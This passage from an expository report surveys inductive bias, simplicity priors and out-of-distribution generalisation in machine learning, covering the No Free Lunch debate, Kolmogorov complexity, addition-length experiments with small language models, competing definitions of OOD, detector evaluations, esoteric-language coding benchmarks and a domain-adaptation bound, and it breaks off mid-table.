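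Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that most standard algorithms do not work from data alone. Minimising empirical risk, for example, requires both a training set and a hypothesis class, and someone has to choose the class. The algorithm can then be justified relative to that choice. If the class contains a good rule and is not too large for the sample, minimising empirical risk will probably find such a rule, and maximising it will not. Cross-validation beats anti-cross-validation in the same relative sense. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no such justification is absolute, because every hypothesis class is a bad choice in some situations.

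This changes what must be justified to answer Hume's problem. The robot's designers need only defend a particular assumption, for example that a dish's material determines whether it survives the dishwasher, rather than a principle that all of nature is uniform. They would defend it with other evidence about materials, which depends on further assumptions, and so on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that this replaces a circular argument with a regress, and they don't claim to have defeated scepticism. But they point out that in real inquiry people question particular assumptions, not the uniformity of nature as a whole.

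Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) respond differently in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, arguing that real data are nothing like the uniform average. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A typical record of two million coin tosses has a complexity of about two million bits because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. Nearly all strings are like the coin-toss record, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

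Labels drawn uniformly at random are almost certainly incompressible, and Goldblum and his co-authors prove that no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough dataset of such labels. But using trained neural networks, they compressed the real labels of two standard image collections and of most of the tabular datasets they tried by far more than chance would allow.

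This is good evidence that the uniform average does not describe the datasets people work with, and it helps to explain why the same few methods succeed on so many of them. It does not solve Hume's problem of induction, because inferring that the next dataset will be compressible from the fact that past ones were is itself inductive. It also concerns whether learnable problems exist, which the paper distinguishes from how a model copes with out-of-distribution inputs. In the corner-pixel example, the labels are as compressible under "cat XOR pixel colour" as under "cat", to within a few bits.

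### Simplicity as the tie-breaker

Those few bits might be enough. If several hypotheses fit the data, a learner could choose the simplest, a policy known as Occam's razor. Kolmogorov complexity makes this policy precise, and in the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned it into a complete method of prediction. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. The learner then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability the program assigned to what happened, and predicts by taking a weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

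Suppose the hypothesis "green" takes 100 bits to write in some programming language, and "grue" takes 130 because it has to specify a date. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial weight, "green" starts with 2^30, or about a billion, times as much weight as "grue". Both hypotheses predict every emerald before 2030 correctly, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same number each time, and the ratio stays the same however many emeralds are observed before then. The data eliminate hypotheses that make wrong predictions, but the choice between these two depends entirely on the initial weights.

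The weights in turn depend on the programming language. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic terms, "grue" might take 100 bits and "green" 130, which would make "grue" the favourite by a billion to one. Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity usually answer with the invariance theorem, which limits how much the language can matter. Take two general-purpose programming languages, A and B. Someone can write an interpreter in A, a program that runs any program written in B. If the shortest B program for some data has length K_B, then the interpreter followed by that program is an A program for the same data. The shortest A program can be no longer than this, so

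K_A ≤ K_B + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, possibly with a different constant. The important point is that c does not depend on the data. If an interpreter takes 1,000 bits and the data take ten million bits to describe, the choice of language hardly affects the result.

In the emerald example, the two hypotheses differ by 30 bits, so a constant of 30 is enough to reverse their order. The theorem limits how much two languages can differ in measuring the same hypothesis, but it determines which of two hypotheses is simpler only if the gap between them is larger than the constants. For any pair of hypotheses, someone can devise a language in which the preferred one is longer. Goodman's objection therefore applies to Kolmogorov complexity as much as to everyday judgements of simplicity. Wolpert had already noted in an early paper,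 *A Mathematical Theory of Generalization*, that there was no known way to define a most reasonable measure of information independently of a model. Measures of intelligence that use Kolmogorov complexity also depend on the choice of language.

A bad choice of language does limited damage over a long run of predictions. Suppose a learner always makes the prediction that has more weight behind it. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of 2^(−130), the learner can make at most 130 mistakes, because the true hypothesis keeps its weight and one more mistake would leave a smaller total than that. In the more convenient language the limit is 100. The wrong language therefore raises the limit by only 30 mistakes, however long the run, but the limit doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction, such as the first of 2030,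 will be right. Solomonoff's method is also uncomputable, since no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so any real learner can only approximate it.

Aaronson and colleagues try to break the tie with another kind of simplicity, which they call sparsity. It favours the hypothesis that depends on the fewest features of the input. "Green" depends only on whether the stone is an emerald, while "grue" also depends on the date. They prove that, under further conditions, sparse rules carry over to a different distribution. But the count depends on how the features are defined. Suppose a sensor reported the date and a combined signal that meant "emerald" before 2030 and "not an emerald" afterwards. "Grue" would then need only the combined signal, and "green" would need both. The paper partly addresses this problem with a version of sparsity that is unaffected by rotating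 the data's coordinates, but the change in this example is not a rotation. The paper's first assumption is that the world reaches a learner through distinguished features, such as sight and sound. That is reasonable for animals and cameras, but it assumes a preference among features that Goodman said the evidence could not supply.

### What neural networks favour

Neural networks seem to be biased towards simplicity, whether or not that bias can be justified. Goldblum and colleagues devised small languages for generating sequences of numbers, so that they could measure each sequence's complexity exactly. The language model GPT-3 was more likely to produce simple sequences than complex ones, and larger versions had a stronger bias. Untrained language models with random parameters had a similar bias. The researchers also rearranged tables of data about advertising clicks and flight delays into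 "images" and trained image-recognition networks on them. These tables have no spatial structure, but the networks still generalised well enough for a compression bound to account for most of their performance, so the bias of an image network is evidently useful well beyond images.

Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied where such a preference comes from. They used networks that classify strings of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 such strings, so there are 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38), almost all of them complex. If every function were equally likely, a network with random parameters would practically never compute a simple one. But the architecture gives simple functions a far higher probability, high enough to offset the much greater number of complex ones. When the researchers weakened this preference by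 changing how they set the initial parameters, the networks generalised worse on simple target functions. They could also use the initial preference and the training data to predict quite accurately which functions ordinary training would find.

These results help to explain why a network would probably learn "cat" and not "cat XOR pixel colour", but the simplest rule is not always the one its developers want. Suppose the corner pixel were red in every cat photograph and yellow in every dog photograph. The simplest rule that fits would then be "red means cat", which depends only on that pixel. A preference for simple functions would lead the network towards this spurious correlation instead of the intended rule.

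In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett argues for choosing the "weakest" hypothesis that fits the data rather than the simplest. The weakest hypothesis rules out the least, so it remains compatible with the most possible continuations. Unlike a hypothesis's length, its weakness depends on what it permits rather than how it is written. Bennett proves that if all tasks in his framework are equally likely, no other criterion does at least as well on every task and better on some. In experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypothesis generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest.

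Bennett's distinction is useful because people often call a rule "simple" to mean either that it is short or that it makes few commitments. But his proof weights tasks equally, which is the kind of assumption that Wolpert's critics rejected, and it counts possibilities within a fixed vocabulary. Weakness also doesn't obviously help with emeralds, because "green" and "grue" each assign exactly one colour to every emerald on every date, so they appear to rule out the same amount.

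### Can a test show that a model learned the rule?

Developers usually deal with these doubts by testing a model out of distribution, on harder or stranger cases than those it was trained on. Barman and colleagues argue that no finite set of tests can establish that a model has learned a rule. Suppose a model trained on sums of up to 20 digits also passes a test on sums of 25 digits. Its longer record of correct answers is still finite, and still fits both addition and a quus-like function that departs from addition at 26 digits.

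They also ran an experiment on addition, where mathematics settles the right answer. They trained small language models on 50,000 examples with numbers of up to n digits, then tested them on numbers of the same lengths and slightly longer ones. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. They gave some models extra help. "Number features" provide more information about the size and digits of each number, as well as additional training signals. "Digit positions" mark the column each digit belongs to, but don't show the model how to carry.

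| Model | n | Help | Up to n digits | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | none | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | none | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | number features | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | none | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | number features | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | digit positions | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
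| Lucie-7B | 30 | none | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | number features | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

Without help, every model in the table did far worse as soon as the numbers were longer than those in training. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on examples of the same kind each time, scored 0%, 10% or 34% on the longest numbers, depending on what the researchers had built into it. The data did not determine how the model continued, and its inductive bias accounted for much of the difference. Better internal information was not enough on its own. When Llama-3.2-1B was given number features, a simple classifier could read the last digit of the sum from its internal state 84.8% of the time, up from 12.7% without them, yet the model still failed on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training.

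The experiment illustrates Kripke's argument but does not confirm it, because the argument does not predict that models will fail and would apply equally to a model that scored 100% at every length anyone tried. The models are also small by the standards of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what leading systems can do. And a model that fails on long numbers may still have learned addition. A person who understands addition will make mistakes with 35-digit numbers, and the researchers acknowledge that longer numbers test a model's ability to represent long numerals as well as its grasp of the procedure.

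Barman and colleagues try to distinguish a system that has the rule but makes slips from one that lacks the rule by how performance declines. The first should get gradually worse, while the second should collapse at the edge of its training data. In a further test, they asked larger models to follow a procedure for column-by-column addition written out in the prompt. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers. The five-digit result fits a constant error rate of about 2% per column, which would give 48% for the longer numbers, so most of this decline looks like an accumulation of slips. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%, where a constant error rate would have left about 25%. Correct answers were also misleading, because only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. The model had mostly reached the right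 answer without carrying out the procedure as written.

The researchers also reply to several objections:

- **Dispositions.** A trained model assigns probabilities to inputs it has never met, so one might say that it has a general disposition to add. They answer that the same evidence fits a disposition to "quadd", and that nothing guarantees that the new inputs follow the old distribution.
- **Built-in biases.** Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure, so designers could build in the right rule. This would provide one particular rule, they answer, and not the ability to acquire new ones.
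- **Learning in the limit.** A learner can assume that a general claim is true until it meets a counterexample, and would then need to change its mind at most once. They answer that this presupposes that the words in the claim keep the same meaning as the cases multiply, which is what Kripke's sceptic disputes.
- **Shared practice.** Kripke's own solution was that a community corrects its members, and an answer is right if it survives that correction. They answer that a model taking a test faces only a fixed list of past judgements. The community's practice also determines which answer is correct without explaining what ability produces it.

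The reply about built-in biases is the least convincing. Nobody needs a bias that works for every rule, and the addition experiment shows how much a well-chosen one can achieve. The reply about shared practice is stronger. In practice, it means that people have to decide what the right continuation is before anyone can score a model on new cases. The rules of arithmetic determine the answer for sums of any length, but someone still has to decide what counts as right for a photograph of an animal that is hard to classify, or a dish of a kind that no kitchen has had before.

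Barman and colleagues recommend testing whether a model can state a general rule and then apply it to new values. On 214 pairs of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when solving the problems directly. When they had to write a formula for one problem and use it on its partner, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a difference that was barely visible in their ordinary accuracy. But the test is finite, so by the researchers' own argument even a perfect score would not prove that a model had the rule. It would rule out rival rules that give a wrong formula or answer on those 214 pairs, but not those that differ only on other problems.

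## What "out of distribution" can mean

The language models in the addition experiment failed on sums longer than those in their training data. Most researchers would call such sums out-of-distribution (OOD), but defining the term in general is harder. Researchers use at least five definitions, and each gets some cases wrong.

### Any difference between distributions

Under the broadest definition, test data are OOD whenever the test distribution differs from the training distribution in any way. In the dish-washing robot's training kitchens, 50% of plates had marks. Suppose 49.8% have marks in a new set of kitchens. With a million plates from each source, a standard statistical test would usually detect the difference, but the error of the rule "marked means dirty" would rise only from 0.1500 to 0.1502. These kitchens would still count as OOD, just like the one with patterned crockery, where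 the error was 0.45.

If any difference between the training and test distributions makes a test out of distribution (OOD), then nearly every test is OOD, because almost any two real datasets differ in some respect. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, call this definition "difference-in-distribution" and criticise it. They warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

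The definition also compares whole distributions, but a robot has to decide whether to trust its judgement about a single plate, which could have come from either set of kitchens. The other four definitions therefore apply to single inputs.

### Inputs outside the support

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. If the training kitchens contained no wooden bowls, a wooden bowl seems to lie outside the support, which makes it OOD on the second definition. Small changes in how often familiar inputs occur no longer count as OOD.

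But very little may lie outside the support. Camera sensors add random noise to every pixel. If the noise follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), every pixel value has some probability, however tiny. Every possible image then has some probability too, including a photograph of a giraffe, so nothing would be OOD. We could exclude images whose probability is negligible, but that would define OOD by probability rather than support.

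The definition also leaves out labels. In the concept shift example, the kitchen with patterned crockery, every input was within the support, yet the error tripled. Any definition based only on inputs has this problem, including the three that follow.

### Low probability density

For continuous measurements, probability density describes how concentrated the probability is around each point. A developer can train a model to estimate the density of the training images, then treat any image with a low estimated density as out of distribution (OOD). *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) explains why this often fails.

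Suppose the training data are numbers from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A second source has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, so its numbers cluster near zero, where the training density is highest. On average, they have a higher density under the training distribution than the training numbers do, so using low density to detect out-of-distribution data will miss them.

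Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They trained a model on CIFAR10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on new CIFAR10 photographs and on photographs of house numbers. The model assigned higher densities to the house numbers. Nalisnick's group concluded that the house-number photographs have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR10 but vary less, like the narrow Gaussian.

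With many dimensions, a region of high density may contain almost no examples. Many people expect it to contain many, which is why they find this result surprising. The LessWrong discussion *the highest probability outcome can be out of distribution* considers a similar effect with dice. Suppose a loaded die gives a six 25% of the time and each other number 15% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 rolls is 100 sixes, which is about 4 × 10^16 times as probable as any particular sequence with 25 sixes. But so many sequences have about 25 sixes that nobody will ever see 100 sixes in 100 rolls, and anyone who did would suspect that the die had been swapped.

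A Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, behaves the same way. The density is highest at the centre, but samples typically lie about 10 units from it, and fewer than one in ten trillion fall within 5 units. An input at the centre would have the highest density but look nothing like the training data.

Density also depends on how the data are recorded. If a sensor reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is uniform over that range. If the software stores the square of the reading instead, the density is higher near 0 than near 1, so the same threshold could accept a reading of 0.95 in the original format but flag it in the squared one. As with "green" and "grue", the data do not determine which format is right.

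Zhang and Wischik accept that low density can identify outliers, the unusual members of a single distribution. To decide which of two distributions an input came from, they recommend the likelihood ratio, which is the input's density under one divided by its density under the other. In the single-number example, the density at 0.05 is about nine times as high under the narrow source as under the training distribution, so the ratio correctly favours the narrow source. If the alternative were a source centred on 10, the ratio at 0.05 would strongly favour the training distribution.

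The likelihood ratio is the best possible test when both the training distribution and the alternative are known, but a developer rarely knows the alternative. Zhang and Wischik show that several popular detection methods amount to likelihood ratios with different substitutes for the alternative. One method corrects the density by how far a standard file compressor can shrink the image, which in effect assumes that OOD images are mostly simple. If Zhang and Wischik are right, whether an input looks OOD depends on which other distribution it might have come from, so measuring the training distribution alone can't determine it.

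### Outside the convex hull

The fourth definition is geometrical. Suppose a camera records each plate's brightness and greasiness, so that each plate can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. The convex hull of the training set is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. In any number of dimensions, the hull consists of every weighted average of training points. A model interpolates when a new point falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside. Many researchers had assumed that neural networks work well because they interpolate.

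Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that interpolation, where a new point falls inside the convex hull of earlier points, almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N earlier points approaches 1 as d grows if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if N is smaller. For d = 100, the threshold is 2^50/100, or about 11 trillion points, nearly nine million times the size of ImageNet. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 dimensions.

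The threshold seems far too low for this purpose. In a 100-dimensional ball, half of the volume lies beyond 99.3% of the radius, so half of all new points are at least that far from the centre. Such a point is outside the hull if no training point lies on or beyond the flat boundary that passes through it at right angles to the line from the centre. The slice of the ball beyond that boundary contains less than one part in 10^93 of the volume, so the training set would need roughly 10^93 points before it was likely to include one there. The figure of 11 trillion appears instead to be the number of points it takes before any one of them falls inside the hull of the others, and correcting it strengthens the paper's conclusion.

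Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also checked standard datasets. They passed images through ResNet18, a network already trained on ImageNet, which turns each image into 512 numbers called features. They picked 10, 20 or 30 features at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
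|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A point that lies outside the hull on 30 features also lies outside it on all 512, so the proportions of points inside the hull can only be the same or lower when all the features are used.

One objection is that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Each frame in a video of a rotating plate has thousands of pixels, but the plate's angle alone determines them all. Balestriero and colleagues reply that new images can still fall outside the hull if the data follow a curve that bends through many dimensions, because the hull depends on the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve.

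In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) applied an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs them, to the activity in the last hidden layer of typical image networks. In the compressed space, most test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images. *Over-parameterization* (2022), which reduces the dimensions differently, reports that classifying images requires significant extrapolation even in a space of 64 features, although the images do not lie very far outside the hull. The same model can therefore count as interpolating or extrapolating, depending on how the data are represented.

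Bonnasse-Gahot also found that being inside the hull did not seem to be the relevant criterion. Balestriero and colleagues agree, since the networks perform very well on images outside it. The hull also fails as a definition of OOD. Ordinary test photographs fall outside it even though they come from the training distribution, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out, and the average of a cat photograph and a dog photograph lies inside it even though no camera would produce that image.

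### Distance in a learned representation

Under the fifth definition, an input is OOD if the network's features for it are far from those for the training data. Features usually reflect the content of an image better than pixels do, so two photographs of the same plate in different light may have similar features. Many OOD detectors, which are meant to warn of unfamiliar inputs, use this distance.

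The definition depends on which features the network has learned. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Nothing in the training had required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped. A distance-based detector ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random image of the training classes with probability 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

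Larger networks have the same difficulty. For four networks trained on ImageNet, a simple classifier could not clearly separate in-distribution from OOD features on the harder datasets, even when given examples of both, which a real detector would not have. On other datasets, the features did contain the necessary information, but it was mixed with many irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features improved the distance-based detector by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the best features for recognising one OOD dataset made the detector worse on others, so a developer would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

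Another common kind of detector treats an input as OOD if the classifier is unsure how to label it. The robot may be unsure whether a plate with one faint smear is "clean" or "dirty", even though its training data contained thousands of such plates. It may also confidently label a straw hat "dirty" because of the hat's texture. Li and colleagues conclude that distance-based detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual, while uncertainty-based detectors measure whether its label is in doubt. Neither establishes whether the input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues also found that larger models, more data and combinations of the two methods did not remove the problem.

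Their argument is convincing for detectors built on a classifier that has seen only in-distribution data. Giving a detector examples of out-of-distribution data helps it catch similar inputs, but *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) found that existing detectors reliably catch only the kinds of unexpected input that their designers had planned for.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) questions whether out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has a correct answer at all. Most benchmarks count an image as OOD if its label does not appear in the training set, so an "African bush elephant" can be OOD for a network that trained on "African elephant". A picture labelled "athlete" can also be OOD even though the athlete is wearing a T-shirt and "T-shirt" is a training class. The paper compares the problem to the paradox of the heap, in which nobody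 can say how many grains of sand one must remove before a heap stops being a heap.

They propose measuring the degree of shift instead. Using features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, they separated the content of an image from its style and divided a large image collection into eight levels of difference on each. The scores of most detectors rose by nearly 40 points out of 100 between the lowest and highest levels of difference in content, so a benchmark's choice of OOD images has a large effect on how good a detector appears. But the scale has the same weakness as the definition it replaces, because it relies on distances in CLIP's features and misses any difference that CLIP does not represent.

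*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guerin et al.) argues that, for safety purposes, developers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions rather than by whether it detects out-of-distribution inputs. Its experiments show that good results on OOD detection can give a false impression of safety. This seems right for the robot. If it correctly recognises a dirty wooden bowl, a warning that bowls are unfamiliar only slows it down, and a mistake about a plate matters even if the plate is familiar.

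### Naming the shift

Even if no single definition works, researchers can at least say which kind of shift they mean. Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of OOD data. The table applies their categories to the robot.

| Type | Example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed distribution | the training photographs, blurred or darkened | give the same answer as before |
| Related distribution | dishes in another country's kitchens | classify them correctly |
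| Complement distribution | shoes, phones and other things that are not dishes | recognise that neither label applies |
| Synthetic distribution | computer-generated patterns of coloured noise | usually, decline to answer |

The distinction matters because, as the last column shows, the robot should classify a blurred plate, which still has a correct label, but should not confidently classify a shoe, which has none. A method that makes the robot less sensitive to detail could improve its performance on blurred plates but also make it more likely to accept a shoe.

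The boundaries are not always clear. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images for research on OOD detection, sorts its OOD test images into near, far, extreme and synthetic categories. Its 25 synthetic types include training images with their colour channels shuffled, which would fit equally well under transformed distributions.

Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues (2023), in *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP*, developed a more detailed scheme for natural language processing (NLP). They classify each experiment along five axes:

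- the motivation, such as practical use, fairness or comparison with human thinking
- the type of generalisation, such as to a new language, a new task or a new combination of familiar parts
- the type of shift, such as covariate shift or label shift
- the source of the shift, which may be a natural difference between two collections of text, a deliberate split of one collection, or artificially generated data
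- the locus of the shift, meaning the stages between which it occurs, such as between pretraining and testing

They applied the scheme to more than 700 published experiments. Most had a practical motivation, and only a few per cent concerned fairness. Covariate shifts were the most common type. The scheme also needs a category for "assumed" shifts, where researchers describe the test data as different from the training data without checking. This often happens because nobody outside the company that built the model knows what it was trained on.

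The same need arises in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found that researchers use "distributional shift" for several different comparisons. They list five things that can change, which for the robot would be where it starts, what its camera reports, how its arm carries out commands, how the dishes respond, and how it earns its reward. In their experiments in a simple simulated world, the ranking of three learning algorithms depended on which of these had changed. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested changes in the observations or in how the system carries out its actions. They recommend that any claim of robustness name the changes tested.

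### OOD tests that are easier than they look

Researchers often create an OOD test by leaving an obvious category, such as one chemical element, out of the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (*Communications Materials*, 2025), Kangming Li and colleagues examined more than 700 such tests. In each, a model had to predict properties of materials with a chemical element or structural symmetry that was missing from its training data. Models, including simple ones based on decision trees, did well on most of the tests.

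The researchers then compared the training and test materials in the space of features that describe them. In most tasks, the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. A compound containing an element absent from the training data can resemble compounds of neighbouring elements closely enough that predicting its properties is a kind of interpolation. In the tasks where models did badly, most of the test materials lay outside those regions, and more training data or longer training helped little there and sometimes made the results worse.

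A team that tested only on the easy tasks would therefore overestimate both how well its model generalises and how much a larger training set would help. The study also supports using distance in feature space as a practical guide, because that distance predicted where the models would fail much better than the list of missing elements did. The features describing each material were evidently relevant to the properties being predicted, unlike the features of a network whose training had never required it to distinguish cats from dogs.

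Evidence from engineering is less direct. Engineers who predict machine failures often build physical laws into their models, partly in the hope that the models will then work in conditions absent from the training data. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) reviewed 212 studies of this approach in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*. The studies consistently reported better predictions than those of conventional models. But purely data-driven models are also said to generalise poorly, to be unable to infer causes and to be hard to interpret, and the reviewers conclude that claims to have improved on some of these limitations lack sufficient evidence. Most of the studies covered a narrow range of equipment, chiefly lithium-ion batteries and bearings, and offered solutions to one specific problem.

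The review can also seem contradictory, because it appears to use "generalise" in two senses, both reasonable. It names poor generalisation as a limitation of purely data-driven models and lists poor extrapolation in its table of limitations, but its table of strengths describes the same models as "generalizable". The strength seems to be that engineers can apply the same method to many kinds of machine, while the limitation is that a trained model fails outside the conditions it was trained on.

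### When the training set is much of the web

The definitions are even harder to apply to large language models. Developers train these models on much of the public web and usually do not publish the data, so outsiders cannot check whether it included a test question or something close to it. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) notes that researchers still lack a mathematical characterisation of out-of-distribution data for natural language. In practice, they look for material that is probably rare in the training data.

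*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five programming languages that people invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a strip of memory and change its contents. Befunge-98 programs run in all directions across a two-dimensional grid. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything by combining a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. All five can in principle express any computation. Python has about 340 to 60,000 times as many public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, depending on which of the five it is compared with, and developers have little commercial reason to train models on these languages.

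The benchmark has 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program must pass all six tests to count as correct. Five models received each problem along with the documentation for the language. In some conditions they also received three solved examples, or up to five rounds of feedback from running their code. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the unusual languages, the highest score was nine problems (11.2%), and no model solved anything above the easiest level. Solved examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models' main limitation was unfamiliarity with the languages.

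In March 2026, the highest score for a coding agent (a model that can run programs and edit files) on the *EsoLang-Bench* website was 13.8% on Brainfuck. By June, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) had reported results for six agents on four of the benchmark's languages, leaving out Unlambda because it ran too slowly. The agents could run code as often as they liked and submit up to three answers to each problem. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

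| Language | GitHub repositories | GPT-5.4 xhigh, best result from prompting | GPT-5.4 xhigh as an agent | GPT-5.4 mini as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 80 | 71 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 9 | 80 | 11 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1 | not tested | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2 | 80 | 17 |

As agents, GPT-5.4 xhigh averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. The low scores from prompting therefore showed what GPT-5.4 xhigh could do with little opportunity to experiment, not that it was unable to program in these languages.

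The table also casts doubt on rarity as a measure of how far a task is from the training data. Brainfuck is the most common of the five languages, but it was the hardest for both agents. GPT-5.4 mini solved 71 problems in Whitespace, which has about a sixteenth as many repositories as Brainfuck. Once an agent can run its code, how hard a language is to write seems to matter more than how often it appears online.

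The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly, a technique called metaprogramming. They did this without being told to. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 xhigh.

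Whether these agents generalised out of distribution depends on what we count as the task. If the task is to write Brainfuck, they partly avoided it by working in a language they knew well. If it is to produce a working program in an unfamiliar language by any means, they succeeded, and reducing an unfamiliar problem to a familiar one is a large part of what people mean by generalising. The second reading is better for judging what an agent can do for a user, and the first for studying what a model learned about Brainfuck. Even on the first reading, 29 problems out of 80 is far more than the five that GPT-5.4 xhigh solved from prompting.

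The researchers also tried to teach the technique to weaker agents. A written description hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. Given Python code for building generators, but no solved problems, Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, while Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7, up from 4. The languages and problems were the same for all three, so how far a task lies beyond an agent's training depends partly on the tools it has and whether it can use them.

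## What can be proved when the distributions differ

A sample from one distribution does not limit how many mistakes a rule can make on another, so a guarantee about the second distribution needs an assumption that connects the two. In *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) define the general problem as learning when the test distribution differs from the training distribution and is unknown during training. They report that researchers have mostly not settled how to describe the difference, and that each branch of research makes its own assumption about it.

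Domain adaptation is an easier case, in which the learner also has some data from the test distribution, usually without labels. The dish-washing team, for example, might have labelled photographs from its training kitchens and unlabelled ones from a new kitchen.

### The domain-adaptation bound

The best-known guarantee for this case comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every rule in the hypothesis class,

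risk on the test distribution ≤ risk on the training distribution + discrepancy + λ.

The team can estimate the risk on the training distribution from its labelled photographs. Any two rules in the class disagree at some rate on each distribution, and the discrepancy is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. It doesn't depend on labels, so the team can estimate it from unlabelled photographs from both places. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of risks on the two distributions that any single rule in the class can achieve. It is small if some rule works well in both places, but checking this requires labels from the new kitchen.

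The proof is short. Let h be the learned rule and h* the rule that achieves λ.

1. Whenever h is wrong about a test case, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. The test risk of h is therefore at most the test risk of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on test cases.
2. That rate is at most the discrepancy plus the rate at which they disagree on training cases.
3. Two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on training cases at most as often as the sum of their training risks. Adding everything up gives the bound.

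The table applies the bound to the rule "marked means dirty" in the three new kitchens from the start of the report, using the same class of four rules.

| New kitchen | Training risk | Discrepancy | λ | Bound | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rinsed plates (covariate shift) | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| after a party (label shift) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
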